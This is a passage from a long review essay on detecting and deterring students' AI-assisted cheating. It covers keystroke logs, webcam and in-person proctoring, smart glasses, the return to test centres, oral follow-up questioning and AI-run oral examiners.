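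The F1 of 0.94 for ordinary AI use in writing is only slightly better than guessing, because 1,253 of the 1,447 real sessions belong to that group. Labelling every real session "ordinary AI use" without looking at the logs would score about 0.93. In programming the same guess would score 0.75, which is better than the classifier. Davalos and Zhang consider this weak separation desirable, because students who use AI as permitted shouldn't be flagged. That is right for a course that allows AI suggestions, but on a course that forbids them the method misses most of the rule-breaking.

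In *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, Asher and colleagues (2026) used a tool that logged the keystrokes of 928 people answering questions on Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. The tool flagged anyone who pasted text or pressed far too few keys for the length of their answer, and the researchers then checked by hand whether the person could have typed it. About 9% of participants had apparently not typed their answers. They outscored the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations and were more than twice as likely to share a location with another participant, which supports the suspicion that many had help. But the log can't show whether the help came from a chatbot or a friend, and Davalos and Zhang note that the tool misses people who mix their own writing with AI text.

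Davalos and Zhang also measured how much of the AI's output people kept. Writers kept 93% of the characters that the AI had inserted. Programmers left intact only 14% of the code suggestions they had accepted, and discarded 62%. One plausible explanation is that programmers can find faulty code by running it, while writers get no error message for a weak paragraph. However, the 93% and 14% figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of characters and the second is a share of whole suggestions, which no longer count as intact once a few characters change.

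The writers behind the 93% may simply have chosen their suggestions well. The suggestions were at most 30 tokens long, and the writers typically paused for nearly three seconds after accepting one. But the log would look much the same if they had stopped thinking, so a student who built an essay by accepting a hundred small suggestions without thought would look like an ordinary collaborator.

### What typing can't show

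Many people would take a log full of hesitations and corrections as proof of authorship. The main objection to this has four steps:

1. A keystroke log records which keys somebody pressed and when.
2. A person can press the same keys, with much the same timing, whether the words are their own or a chatbot's.
3. If a record is about equally likely in both cases, its likelihood ratio is close to 1, so it doesn't favour either explanation.
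4. The log is therefore evidence that a person typed the essay, but not that this person thought of the words.

The first step is true and the third is arithmetic, so the argument depends on the second. That step is false for careless copyists, who rarely go back to change anything. Tran and colleagues mention an earlier analysis of a project on the course they studied. Most of the students whose work instructors considered highly suspicious had typed their code, but their logs still stood out because they had spent little time actively working and had written the code almost straight through. The second step is much closer to the truth for careful copyists. In *On the Insecurity of Keystroke-Based AI Authorship Detection*, Condrey (2026) tested several classifiers and concluded that timing alone can confirm that a human operated the keyboard, but not that the human originated the text.

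A log of the writing process can be strong evidence that a student pasted an essay, but a normal-looking log is only weak evidence that she composed it. Even proof that she composed every sentence would not show where the argument came from, since a student working from a chatbot's outline will pause and revise like any other writer.

One reply is that a record should track the development of ideas as well as the typing. Condrey (2026), in *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification*, proposes comparing each pause with the difficulty of the text that follows. People tend to pause before hard passages when composing because they have to work them out, while their speed when copying depends mostly on typing skill. According to the paper, the rank correlation between difficulty and pause length is typically 0.35 to 0.55 for composing and below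 0.15 for copying.

The idea is sensible, but the results aren't yet good enough to support a misconduct case. On essays by 4,971 writers, a classifier that included a version of this measure had an AUROC of 0.83 against several kinds of imitation. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, it would catch only about 16% of the imitations at a false positive rate of 1%.

Condrey also suggests checking whether the successive versions of a text make sense as a train of thought. A student might drop her thesis after reading a source that contradicts it, then rebuild two paragraphs around a weaker claim. Most teachers would find such a history more persuasive than typing rhythm. But this is still a proposal. A chatbot can supply the revised thesis as easily as the original, and many honest students write a single draft the night before the deadline and leave no such history.

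Davalos and Zhang, like Tran and colleagues, want a flag to start a conversation rather than count as proof. The student and the instructor would go through the timeline together, and the student could explain an odd paste. *Editrail*'s tool lets an instructor send the student questions about the recorded work. A conversation makes a false flag less harmful only if the instructor is willing to believe the student, and it doesn't make false flags rarer.

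Human reviewers may find it difficult to judge a case impartially once software has raised an alarm. In *When Machines Mislead* (2025), Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee of Duolingo, which runs an online English test, planted fake "copy-typing" alerts in real exam sessions without telling the proctors. The researchers observed confirmation bias among the proctors, whose judgements also differed with the test-taker's nationality.

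### Honest work that looks like delegation

Someone who drafts in another program and pastes in the result leaves nearly the same record as Carl, as does someone who dictates, continues work begun offline or starts from a teacher's template. Tran and colleagues describe an earlier tool that let programming students check their own logs for signs of plagiarism. It flagged nearly every file, because the assignments began with starter code that the students had to paste in.

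The false positive rates from Davalos and Zhang's datasets don't account for honest students who draft elsewhere and paste their work in, because the participants did short tasks in the editor that was recording them. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 students delegate a whole essay, and that 5% of the other 980 draft theirs elsewhere. A tool that flags every large paste would flag the 20 and 49 honest students, so 71% of its flags would be false. A course can avoid most of these false flags by telling students to write in the recorded editor, but it then has to make exceptions for those who can't. A student who uses speech recognition may produce no keystrokes, and Condrey warns that motor impairments, screen readers and eye-gaze devices change the timing for reasons unrelated to thinking.

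Second-language writers also pause differently, because they spend longer searching for words. How this affects a detector's errors depends on what it measures. Condrey expects these pauses to make copying look more like composing on his correlation measure, so it might miss more copying by second-language writers without falsely accusing more of them. He also reports that Jiang and others found negligible differences between demographic groups in how keystroke detectors performed on large writing assessments, apart from small effects of gender. Results from test essays may not hold for coursework that students write over several weeks. Davalos and Zhang recommend that institutions measure false positives for each subgroup before using such a tool.

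The writing system matters too. *LLM-Assisted Cheating Detection in Korean Language via Keystrokes* (2025) applies the approach to Korean, but Condrey advises against using thresholds set on English for other scripts without new tests.

A harder question may change a student's typing rhythm, so comparing students with their own earlier keystroke logs can mislead. *Stability and Contextual Sensitivity of Keystroke Process Features* describes earlier work in which only a limited subset of keystroke features was even moderately consistent when the same people wrote on different essay questions.

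### Privacy and the falsely accused

Keystroke logging is less invasive than a webcam, as the Korean paper argues, but a log of coursework may cover weeks of work. The data can also identify people. Mehta and colleagues cite research suggesting that 100 key presses can be enough to pick one person out of a database of 1,000. Condrey suggests rounding all times to five milliseconds, which should obscure typing rhythm more than it obscures the long pauses for thought. His estimate of the privacy gained is a projection.

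Collecting less data is probably a better protection. Davalos and Zhang say the features they used can be computed from logs that leave out the text and record changes as rarely as every 45 seconds. They also want institutions to tell students in advance what the software records and to show them the same timeline instructors see.

Most students seem to accept being recorded. Tran and colleagues surveyed a 158-student introductory programming course that required Provena, and analysed 73 replies. About 70% would be happy to keep using it if it worked without bugs, and 22% felt pressure from the recording. Half worried that it would flag their normal habits as suspicious. One student feared being flagged for getting the code right first time, though the tool didn't work that way. The instructors weren't using the logs to accuse anyone that term, and one of the researchers had designed Provena.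 The answers may therefore be more favourable than they would be in a course that used the logs to punish students.

Some of the students liked having a record that could clear them. This could matter in cases like those at Washington State University, where a detector's score was the only evidence against some students. How much a log helps depends on what it contains. Suppose a detector's flag has raised the probability of AI assistance to 95%, and the student then produces an ordinary log of one evening's typing. If 95% of honest students could produce such a log, and so could 40% of those who used AI, the probability falls only to 89%. If she instead has two weeks of changing drafts, which 60% of honest students and 3% of the others could show, it falls to 49%. (All four percentages are invented, and the calculation treats the flag and the log as independent.)

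Under these assumptions, 40% of honest students would have no such drafts to show. Some write quickly, and others may work on paper or in a program that saves only the final version. If a course never asked students to keep a record, a panel shouldn't treat the lack of one as evidence against them.

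## Supervised exams, in person and by webcam

A supervised exam controls the conditions in which candidates work, so they don't have to prove how they worked and nobody has to infer it from the text, the scores or a log. If 200 of 1,000 students would use AI on a take-home test, and supervision prevents or deters 90% of them, 20 results are still misleading, and the examiner hasn't accused anyone. A detector that caught 90% of the 200 would also leave 20 misleading results, but the university would have to pursue 180 cases against students who cheated and, at a 1% false positive rate, eight against students who didn't. The drawback of supervision is that nobody can count the candidates who got round it.

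### What each measure covers

Proctoring means supervising a test, in person or through a webcam and software. It combines several measures against different ways of getting help.

| Measure | What it can reveal or prevent | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Somebody else sitting the test | Help that arrives after the check |
| Locked browser | Other tabs and programs on the exam computer | Phones, paper notes and other computers |
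| Webcam, microphone and gaze flags | Another person, speech, long looks away | Hands and lap, and the reason for a look |
| Log of the exam page | Copying, right-clicks, leaving the page | What the candidate did after leaving it |
| Human invigilator | Behaviour anywhere in the room | A tiny screen or earpiece |
| Device ban with inspection | Phones, watches and recognisable smart glasses | Devices that look like ordinary clothing or glasses |
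| Test centre | Use of the candidate's own computer and room | Devices worn on the body, leaked questions |

Adding measures helps only if they cover what the existing ones miss. The identity check, the locked browser and the webcam can all miss a phone in the lap of a candidate at home. In an exam hall, an invigilator walking between the desks has a fair chance of seeing one.

### The Twente experiment

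The University of Twente in the Netherlands tested webcam proctoring during the pandemic, before ChatGPT existed. *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio* (Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues, 2021) describes a mock exam that 30 computer science students took under Proctorio, a program that records the webcam, the microphone and activity on the computer. The researchers asked six students to cheat by technical methods of their own choosing, five to act nervously, and 19 to behave as they would in a real exam. Proctorio compares each student with the group and calculates a suspicion level from 0 to 100, where 60 or more counts as high. Staff who didn't know the students' roles then reviewed the recordings.

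Proctorio flagged none of the six cheats and none of the 24 honest students. The reviewers caught one cheat and wrongly suspected one honest student. With so few participants, the software's true catch rate could be as high as about 40%, and its false positive rate as high as about 12%. Proctorio also ranks recordings by suspicion level, and Eindhoven University of Technology recommends that staff always review the top fifth. At the default settings, that fifth included one of the six cheats, about as many as a random selection would. Bergmans and colleagues then tuned the settings separately for each cheat, knowing who they were, but three of the six still stayed outside the top fifth.

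The reviewers' reports explain some of these failures. Laptop cameras showed nothing below the chest, and the room scans were often blurred or left out the desk. Every reviewer got bored watching whole recordings and switched to clicking on the moments the software had highlighted, so they were likely to miss anything the software had missed. Some of the highlighted moments were only street noise or students looking down to work on paper.

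The six cheats were more skilled than most students and could compare ideas with one another, so Proctorio might catch more people in an ordinary class. However, an earlier informal trial at Twente found that it could hardly detect paper notes either. Motherboard reported that a Proctorio spokesperson responded to the experiment by citing three studies with larger samples, none of which was a controlled experiment. The gaps in coverage are probably more damaging now, because a student with a hidden phone can get answers from AI without needing a knowledgeable friend.

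Bergmans and colleagues compare the software to a placebo. Most of their participants thought it would prevent cheating, and that belief alone may deter some students. The deterrent would presumably weaken once students learned how few cheaters the software catches.

### Logs of behaviour during the exam

Exam software can also log what candidates do on the page. Akçapınar (2025), in *Detecting AI-Assisted Cheating in Online Exams Through Behavior Analytics*, analysed the logs of 52 first-year students at a Turkish university who took a programming final in a computer laboratory, with their instructor present. The exam had 25 multiple-choice questions in random order, with 90 seconds for each, so copying from a neighbour would have been difficult. But some students used their own computers, and browser extensions can now answer such questions within seconds. Using an extension tends to leave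 traces in the log, such as selected text, right-clicks and exits from the exam page.

A clustering algorithm put 34 students who showed none of these behaviours into one group, with an average score of 41. Another 17, a third of the class, fell into four groups with suspicious patterns, and those groups averaged between 57 and 83. The remaining student had only selected text, which some people do as they read, and scored 32.

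In *Early Prediction of AI-Assisted Cheating Risk in Online Exams Through Learning Analytics*, Akçapınar (2026) labelled the same students again, this time question by question. The instructions had forbidden copying text, right-clicking and leaving the page. Students who did any of these on at least five of the 25 questions counted as high-risk, and 23 of the 52 (44.2%) did. Thirteen of the high-risk students scored 80 or more, while no low-risk student scored above 76.

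Nobody confirmed that any of the 23 had cheated, and Akçapınar describes the label as a proxy for risk. Changing the definition also raised the suspicious share from 33% to 44% for the same behavior. Still, the results are hard to explain innocently. In the first eight weeks of the course, the high-risk students had opened about half as many course pages as the others and submitted fewer than half as many assignments, yet they did far better in the exam. Some may have already known how to program and skipped the material, but that wouldn't explain why they kept breaking the exam's rules. Having an invigilator in the room may therefore not have stopped many of them from cheating.

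Akçapınar also tested whether activity in those first eight weeks could predict who would be high-risk. The best model classified 73.1% of students correctly, compared with 55.8% for labelling everybody low-risk. It identified 14 of the 23 high-risk students and wrongly flagged five of the other 29, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 3.5. In a class where 10% of students were high-risk, only 28% of the flagged students would be high-risk, and some of those high-risk students might not be cheating. Akçapınar recommends using the predictions for reminders and academic support, not for disciplinary cases. This is clearly right, because the model flags students months before they could break any rule.

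AI agents that operate a browser on their own could make such predictions worthless. If an agent opens an online course's pages, plays its videos and submits its assignments, the activity log no longer shows how much the student studied. A supervised final exam would probably expose a student who had learned nothing, but it wouldn't make the log a reliable measure of studying.

### How far unsupervised scores exceed supervised ones

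If unsupervised candidates get forbidden help, they should score higher than similar candidates under supervision. Most of the pre-ChatGPT experiments that Bergmans and colleagues review found this, but the size of the gap varied widely. Alessio and others found that unsupervised students scored 14% higher on a medical terminology test and took twice as long. Hylton and others found a gap of only 3%, which they attributed to the anxiety of being watched. Dendir and Maxwell found that scores fell by 10% to 20% on average when two online courses adopted a webcam tool in 2018. A fall of that size suggests that the tool deterred a lot of cheating, even if it caught hardly anyone.

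Supervision can also change who takes the test. In an experiment by Karim and others, 30% of participants withdrew from the supervised version and 19% from the unsupervised one. If the weaker candidates were the ones who left, the supervised average was too high and the measured gap too small.

Weiner and Hurtz compared webcam and in-person supervision with more than 14,000 participants and found similar scores. *Online proctored assessment during COVID-19*, which used data from a Dutch economics programme, found no convincing evidence that webcam exams led to more cheating than exams in a hall. These results are more favourable to webcams than those of the Twente experiment, probably because most students in real exams weren't trying to beat the software. Both studies date from before students had AI assistants.

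Inflated scores might still rank students correctly. *Unproctored online exams provide meaningful assessment of student learning* (Chan and Ahn, 2023) compared exams that the same students took in person and then, after the spring 2020 lockdown, online without supervision. The scores correlated strongly for nearly 2,000 students in 18 courses, and Chan and Ahn concluded that cheating was either uncommon or ineffective. Newton (2023) replied in *The validity of unproctored online exams is undermined by cheating* that such exams are too insecure to be meaningful.

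A strong correlation is good evidence about how students rank but not about the level of their scores. If every student gained 15 points by cheating, the correlation would not change. It falls only when some students gain more than others. If honest scores and the gains from cheating each have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the gains are independent of ability, the correlation between honest and inflated scores is 10/√(10² + 10²), or about 0.71.

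In *Unmonitored Online Exams*, Lannin, Flinn and colleagues (2026) found a much weaker relationship between unmonitored and in-person scores soon after ChatGPT's release. Two personality psychology classes took identical in-person exams during the term. The spring 2022 class of 153 students then took a multiple-choice final in person, while the spring 2023 class of 160 took theirs online without monitoring. The online scores were significantly higher and correlated only weakly with earlier exam scores, whereas the in-person scores correlated strongly. The format of the final predicted a student's score better than earlier performance did. Some students may have used notes or asked friends instead of using a chatbot, but either way the online final was a poor measure of what they knew.

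A Norwegian course on organisation and leadership made the opposite change. *Assessment Validity in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) covers 1,066 students, who took the exam at home with all materials allowed from 2021 to 2024, and in a supervised room without any materials in 2025. Failures rose sharply in 2025 and middling grades became rarer, while the share of top grades hardly changed. Losing their notes and textbooks may explain much of the students' difficulty. AI may also have helped weak students pass the take-home exams, but the grade distributions were broadly similar in all four of those years, and few students, if any, can have used ChatGPT in the first two. If AI were the main cause, grades should have improved in 2023 and 2024, unless the markers became stricter as the writing got better.

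The evidence of AI use is clearer in larger datasets. The Decoder describes a UC Berkeley study of more than 500,000 grades at a large Texas university. After ChatGPT's release, the share of A grades rose by 13 percentage points in courses with a lot of writing and programming. The increase was 16 points larger in homework-heavy courses than in those that relied more on supervised exams. Generally looser standards would have raised grades in both kinds of course, so they can't easily explain the difference. The article also covers a study of more than 26,000 Chinese school pupils. Six months after the pupils started using AI, their homework scores had risen by 18% and their exam scores had fallen by 20%, so a teacher who saw only the homework would have thought the pupils were improving.

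### Smart glasses

The security of an exam hall depends on whether invigilators can recognise a device. In 2026 an invigilator at the University of Auckland in New Zealand noticed a student wearing smart glasses in a test, although an announcement had just banned them. Staff removed the glasses and let the student finish, and the university later imposed a penalty that it would not disclose, according to fijivillage's *Uni student penalised after being caught wearing smart glasses in test* (2026). A device ban makes such cases much easier to prove, because wearing the glasses breaks the rule whether or not they supplied any answers. The University of Helsinki's *The same rules apply for smart glasses as for other technical devices* (2026) takes the same approach, treating smart glasses in an exam like a phone.

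Liu reports two cases in May 2026 on an English test that South Korean employers use in hiring (*AI glasses are aiding cheating in exams. Test-obsessed Asia is ground zero*). In Taiwan, proctors at a medical school's entrance exam noticed a candidate staring oddly at the paper, then found that the frame of the candidate's glasses was giving off heat. Thomas Corbin, who studies assessment at Deakin University in Australia, told Times Higher Education that most known cases were discovered by "happenstance" (*‘Checkmate’ looms for traditional tests amid AI glasses epidemic*, 2026). He is probably right, in which case the number of known cases doesn't show how many candidates wear such glasses.

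Engineers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology used a commercial pair of smart glasses to send the questions from an undergraduate exam to a language model and display its answers on the lenses. The answers scored 92.5%, against a class average of 72%, which would have placed them among the top five of more than 100 students. The engineers did not test whether an invigilator would have noticed.

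Examiners have responded mainly with inspections. China required the screening of all glasses at its national college entrance exam in June 2026. Global Times' *Guangdong university punishes students for using smart glasses to cheat in exams* (2026) reports that South China Agricultural University disciplined several students for bringing in smart glasses and other devices, and that black-framed glasses get an especially thorough check there. Because some students need glasses to read, the University of Central Florida advises teachers to tell students in advance to bring an ordinary prescription pair. In England, The News International's *Smart glasses could drive next wave of exam cheating, UK watchdog warns* (2026) reports that malpractice involving devices was already the most common kind among students in exams when the regulator, Ofqual, warned about smart glasses.

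Corbin and his colleagues think inspections can't work. In Times Higher Education's *‘No defence’ against wearable AI in exams, researchers warn* (2026), they argue that a ban nobody can enforce produces an "enforcement illusion", in which a university keeps describing its exams as AI-free without good grounds. They add that a ban would make staff suspicious of hearing aids and religious dress. Corbin suggests that universities might stop holding exams and use assessments that don't separate students from technology.

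The concern about suspicion is fair, and the inspections at South China Agricultural University already single out people by the look of their glasses. But an imperfect ban can still be worthwhile. Take-home work gives every student the opportunity to use AI secretly, while in an exam hall only students with a suitable device and enough nerve can do so. Assessments that allow AI avoid enforcement problems, but they can't certify unaided performance. Corbin's argument will be much stronger if undetectable devices become common. Meta's AI glasses alone sold more than seven million pairs in 2025.

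Small cameras can also be used to leak exam questions. Jha (2026), in *Unis are going back to in‑person exams*, notes that the University of Sydney was investigating allegations that people had used miniature cameras to record exam content and distribute it online. Leaked questions can help anyone who is given the same ones later, even a candidate who brings no device.

### The return to test centres

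Two large testing bodies have largely given up on remote exams. ACCA, a global accounting body, stopped selling most remote on-demand exams in November 2025 and moved its scheduled exams to centres in March 2026. ACCA's *FAQs on the limited availability of remote exams* lists exceptions for countries without a centre and for one diploma in sustainability. The only reason the page gives for the change is "technology". But according to Scottish Financial News' *ACCA abandons remote exams as AI cheating outpaces safeguards*, ACCA's chief executive, Helen Brand, said that online safeguards could not keep pace with cheating methods, particularly those that use AI.

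The LSAT, the admissions test for American law schools, followed in August 2026. Krinsky, in *Evolving How We Deliver the LSAT to Increase Test Security*, gave security as the main reason and did not mention AI. She wrote that remote candidates were about 40% of test takers but accounted for most score holds, which delay a result while the organisation checks it. A remote candidate was therefore at least 1.5 times as likely as a test-centre candidate to have a score held. A home test also gives the organisation more reasons to check, so the difference doesn't show that remote candidates cheated more.

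Organised cheating had already led to the suspension of online LSAT testing in mainland China. Krinsky, in *Temporarily Suspending Online LSAT Testing in Mainland China*, blamed companies there that sell cheating services for many tests. The suspension also shut out honest candidates. ABA Journal reports that the LSAT has no in-person testing in China, so October 2025 was the last sitting on the mainland until further notice.

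### Costs for candidates

For other candidates, the main difficulty is travel. In PQ Magazine's *Remote exams U-turn*, British accountancy students said that Northern Ireland had one ACCA centre and Devon and Cornwall had none. One student faced a round trip of 280 miles. The LSAT allows a remote test for candidates who live more than 180 miles or three hours from a centre, according to Krinsky's *Registration Is Open for the 2026-2027 LSAT Testing Cycle*. Someone two and a half hours away gets no exemption and may have to pay for a hotel, an expense that The Daily Texan's *National law school admissions test removes remote option* (2026) also mentions.

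Both bodies make arrangements for disabled candidates. The LSAT permits a remote test if a centre can't provide a medically necessary accommodation, while ACCA offers support within its centres. But using an accommodation can attract suspicion. RNZ's *Neurodivergent student quits University of Canterbury after being accused of cheating* (2025) describes a student with Asperger's syndrome and ADHD who had permission to use a computer for spell-checking in exams. The university accused him of going online during an exam and took six weeks to clear him, and he left the university.

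Remote exams save candidates the journey but put a camera in their homes. The Twente students worried about having to film their rooms, who would see the recordings, and how long the university would keep them. They generally preferred exams on campus, with webcams only for people who couldn't get there. The software can also fail in the middle of an exam period. RNZ's *Universities give up using software to detect AI in students' work* (2025) reports that Massey University in New Zealand stopped using automated monitoring for online exams after a major technical failure in 2024.

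Exam halls also have educational drawbacks. A three-hour exam can't test whether a student can search an archive for a fortnight, abandon a bad argument and rebuild the essay around a better one. *Assessment Validity in the Age of Generative AI* also warns that exams without AI may create artificial conditions for students whose jobs will involve using it. Timed exams also reward speed, which many courses don't aim to measure. Ruth, who writes in her second language and normally revises her English for days, would have only an afternoon. If the course is meant to certify historical reasoning, her mark could understate her ability, even though the exam would stop Carl's from overstating his.

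## Questioning candidates about their own work

A three-hour exam can't test work that takes a fortnight, but a university can let students do that work at home and then question them about it in person, so that only the conversation needs supervision. Oral follow-ups rest on the assumption that whoever did the work can explain, vary and extend it. Ruth should be able to say why she trusted one source over another, what would remain of her argument without it, and whether the argument also fits a country she left out. Carl, who handed in an essay written by a chatbot, probably can't answer similar questions about his.

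### What a good or bad answer proves

Students sometimes fail to explain work they wrote themselves. They may freeze, forget what they wrote two months earlier, or know what they mean but not how to say it in English. Such failures were common before ChatGPT. *Students Struggle to Explain Their Own Program Code* (Lehtinen, Lukkarinen and Haaranen, 2021) describes a 2020 online introductory course in Finland in which students were asked about small programs they had just submitted. Of the 72 students whose first program passed all its automatic tests, 27 got at least one question wrong, often the one about where the program's input values came from. On a later program, 20 of 66 did. Some of these students may have copied their code. Others may have answered carelessly, because any answer earned the points, and Lehtinen and colleagues suspect that poor English explains some of the mistakes.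 *Let's Ask AI About Their Programs* (2024) cites research in which students starting their second programming course failed simple questions about their own code about as often as novices did.

If a third of students who wrote their own work fail a question about it, students who didn't write theirs can be at most three times as likely to fail. In a class where 20% of students handed in an AI's work, failing would therefore raise the probability that a student had done so to at most 43%. Failing an easier question is stronger evidence. Only one of Lehtinen's students with a working program couldn't name its two inputs. But somebody who had only read the program could also name them, so such a question would catch few people.

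People who didn't write the work sometimes pass, as Carl might if he had a week to study the chatbot's essay. *Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026) describes a student at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, in a course that allowed AI, whose code looked strongly machine-generated, with the same pattern repeated across four files. An AI examiner questioned the student, who explained the program step by step and scored 92. The system recorded authorship as "established", which may have been wrong, since a student can learn how a program works after an AI has written it. Another student couldn't explain a command in their script, then said they hadn't written that line. That admission is better evidence about who wrote the code than how well or badly a student explains it.

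So questioning measures what a student understands now, and is only indirect evidence of who did the work. Measuring understanding is enough for many purposes. *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (Ipeirotis and Rizakos, 2026) argues that a student who rehearses until they can answer arbitrary follow-up questions has learned the material. That seems right if the course certifies understanding. But a disciplinary panel has to decide whether Carl broke a rule in March, and what he has learned since then doesn't settle that. Having him walk through his revision history would give the panel better evidence of authorship.

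The difference also matters when a course certifies the ability to produce something. *Let's Ask Students About Their Programs, Automatically* (2021) cites research suggesting that students can usually explain code before they can write comparable code. Carl might therefore pass an oral exam on a program he could not have written. An examiner who needs to know whether he can write one should ask him to change the program during the exam.

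### Formats and staff time

A full oral exam replaces the written paper with a conversation. *A Multi-Institutional Assessment of Oral Exams in Software Courses* (Ohmann and Novak, 2025) found this practical for classes of about 20. A determined teacher can manage larger classes. In Faculty Focus' *What I Learned from Giving 71 Oral Exams in 12 Days*, a history teacher tired of AI-written essays describes offering half-hour slots, which comes to about 35 hours of examining.

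An interactive oral is a short, fairly informal conversation about something the student has made. In HERDSA's *Interactive orals at scale*, teachers at the University of Queensland describe holding 230 of them, ten minutes each, about lesson plans. The conversations took about 38 hours, and the teachers also had to book rooms for three weeks and follow up with students who missed appointments. Several students tried to read from scripts. Some who wrote weak essays showed much deeper understanding in conversation, while a few strong writers struggled to speak. The teachers felt they could judge each student's understanding within about two minutes. They may have been right, but nobody checked. A strong writer who speaks badly could have used AI or could simply be a poor speaker.

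Teams of assistants can question everyone in a large course. Sarne and colleagues describe a trial by Ellis and others in which 21 staff gave each of 628 students two five-minute oral exams. This took about 180 staff hours, or 17 minutes per student. For two terms, Kannam, Yang and colleagues (2024) tried live interviews about take-home work in a large data-programming course.

At Utah State University, 96 beginning programmers each had a weekly 15-minute interview about their code. *Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* reports that the course put no limits on AI in the assignments but based 70% of each assignment's mark on the interview. Pasted text rose from 61% to 68% of the characters students entered, yet they spent about as long on their work as the previous year's class, which was not allowed to use AI. Their scores on two supervised exams were not significantly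 different from those of earlier classes, and 90% said that the interviews motivated them to understand their code. These results can't be attributed to the interviews alone, because the course also moved its lectures to video and used class time for exercises. The exams used multiple-choice and drag-and-drop questions, so they don't show whether these students could write a program unaided.

### How many students a random check must reach

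A course can save time by questioning only a random sample, as long as the risk deters the rest. Suppose Carl expects 60 marks for his own essay and 70 for the chatbot's, a gain G of 10. If an oral check exposes him, he ends up L marks below his honest 60. Let s be the share of students the course questions, and c the probability that questioning exposes somebody like Carl. He gains G with probability 1 − sc and loses L with probability sc, so cheating is a bad bet on average if

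s > G / (c(G + L)).

The table applies this to a course of 1,000 students, with ten-minute checks that expose 70% of the cheats who are checked. All the figures are invented.

| If the check exposes Carl | Marks lost (L) | Students to question | Hours of questioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| His essay gets 40 | 20 | 477 | 80 |
| His essay gets zero | 60 | 205 | 34 |
| This essay and another of equal weight get zero | 120 | 110 | 18 |

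If the checks exposed only 35%, the course would have to question about twice as many students. It also has to announce the checks in advance and draw the names after the deadline, since the checks wouldn't deter students who knew they wouldn't be questioned.

With a harsh penalty, a course can deter cheating by questioning only a small sample of students, but the penalty needs better evidence than a short conversation usually provides. If 200 of the 1,000 students cheated, a random sample of 205 would include about 41 of them, and the checks would expose 29. If a third of the 164 honest students in the sample also failed to explain their work, that would add about 55, so about two-thirds of the students who failed the check would be honest. Giving them all zero for misconduct would be indefensible. The course could instead have them take a supervised test of the same material, which is fair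 to Ruth if she froze. But that would threaten Carl less, so the course would have to question more students.

### Examiners run by AI

AI examiners remove most of the staff time needed to question candidates. The idea developed partly from software that writes questions about a student's own program. According to Sarne and colleagues, the multiple-choice questions in *Automated Questions About Learners' Own Code Help to Detect Fragile Knowledge* (2023) cited line numbers in the student's program and used the student's own variable names as wrong answers. Newer systems hold a conversation, adapt to the answers and propose a grade. Challen and Zilles tested one at the University of Illinois in *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026), and Ipeirotis and Rizakos tested another at New York University (NYU).

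| | Bar-Ilan | NYU | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 247 | 36, then 37 | 11 |
| Format | Typed, 16 minutes, at a locked computer | Spoken, 22 then 30 minutes on average, at home | Typed, about 20 to 30 minutes, mostly unsupervised practice |
| Cost of AI per exam | At most $1.37 on average | $0.29, then about $0.96, plus a $99 monthly voice subscription | $0.27 (median) |
| Human check on grades | Appeals and informal sampling | Informal regrading of 36 exams | Blind regrading of 10 transcripts |

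At Bar-Ilan, the examiner reads the student's code and asks three questions about specific lines, adjusting the difficulty after each answer. A separate AI grader marks the transcript without direct access to the code, so tidy code can't directly raise the oral mark. Another marks the code without seeing the transcript. On the last of three exercises, the two marks had a correlation of −0.07, so the code mark was practically useless for predicting how well a student could explain the code. The oral mark had a correlation of 0.42 with the student's average grade across the degree, while the code mark showed no clear relationship with that average.

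The correlation between oral marks and degree grades is decent evidence that the oral exam measures something academic, but part of what it measures may be fluency. Students who typed more got higher marks, and controlling for the length of their answers reduces the correlation to 0.35. No human examiner independently marked the same exams. All five appeals against oral marks succeeded, though that is a small number out of 461 graded results.

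A single short exam is also unreliable. The same student's marks on two exercises correlated only 0.31. Careless grading isn't the cause, since the AI grader gave nearly the same mark when it reread a transcript. Human examiners did about as well in Ellis's trial, where the correlation between two orals was 0.34. If r is the correlation between two sittings, the average of k sittings has a reliability of

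kr / (1 + (k − 1)r),

where 1 would mean that chance plays no part. With r = 0.31, two sittings give 0.47, and reaching 0.8 would take nine. This is pessimistic, because some students really did understand one exercise better than the other. Still, a university shouldn't let one 16-minute conversation decide whether somebody passes a course.

The NYU system has three AI models from different companies grade each transcript separately, then read one another's reasoning and revise. Before revising, all three gave the same score on 29% of the rubric's items in the first class and 49% in the second. Afterward, they agreed on 74% and 86%. Ipeirotis and Rizakos think the models revised their scores because of evidence in the transcripts, but acknowledge that the models may simply have conformed. In either case, the later figures don't measure independent agreement, just as a marker who has heard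 a detector's score can't independently confirm it. The course's instructor graded more leniently than two of the models but conceded most points after reading their evidence. Ipeirotis and Rizakos accept that agreement among the models doesn't show that the grades are right.

At Illinois, the AI examiner graded too generously. It gave its top grade to 20 of 40 attempts, but a different model that read the finished transcripts gave that grade to only two. The original model was nearly as strict when it reread them, so the leniency came from grading during the conversation. Challen and Zilles traced part of the problem to follow-up questions that contained pieces of the answer, which let students get credit for repeating a term the examiner had just used. Human examiners can make the same mistake, and the NYU examiner may too, since Fortune (2026) reports that it gives clues to students who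 stumble. Challen and Zilles plan to base the official grade on a second reading of the whole transcript. They also regraded ten transcripts themselves and agreed exactly on six, while the two AI rereaders agreed on seven.

AI examiners can also be predictable. NYU's examiner was told to pick one of eight case studies at random, but it chose the same one in six of its first seven exams, so early candidates could have told later ones which case to expect. The developers fixed this by using ordinary code to pick the case at random. According to NYU Stern's *The oral exam is no longer a small-class luxury*, the tool has now reached more than 2,500 students at over 20 universities, although nobody has yet published a blinded comparison of its grades with those of human experts.

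### Nerves, accents and strict examiners

Most of the NYU students who answered a survey found the oral exam more stressful than a written one, 83% in the first class and 63% in the second. The software caused some of the stress. In the first class, the examiner asked several questions at once in 31% of its questioning turns, interrupted students who paused for five seconds, and used a clone of a professor's voice that students called aggressive. In the second class, it had a calmer voice, allowed longer pauses and asked several questions at once less often, which may be why fewer students complained of stress. Lack of practice doesn't seem to be the main explanation, because all nine respondents who had taken an oral exam before found this one more stressful. But some students with anxiety-related accommodations said that facing an AI was easier for them than a typical exam.

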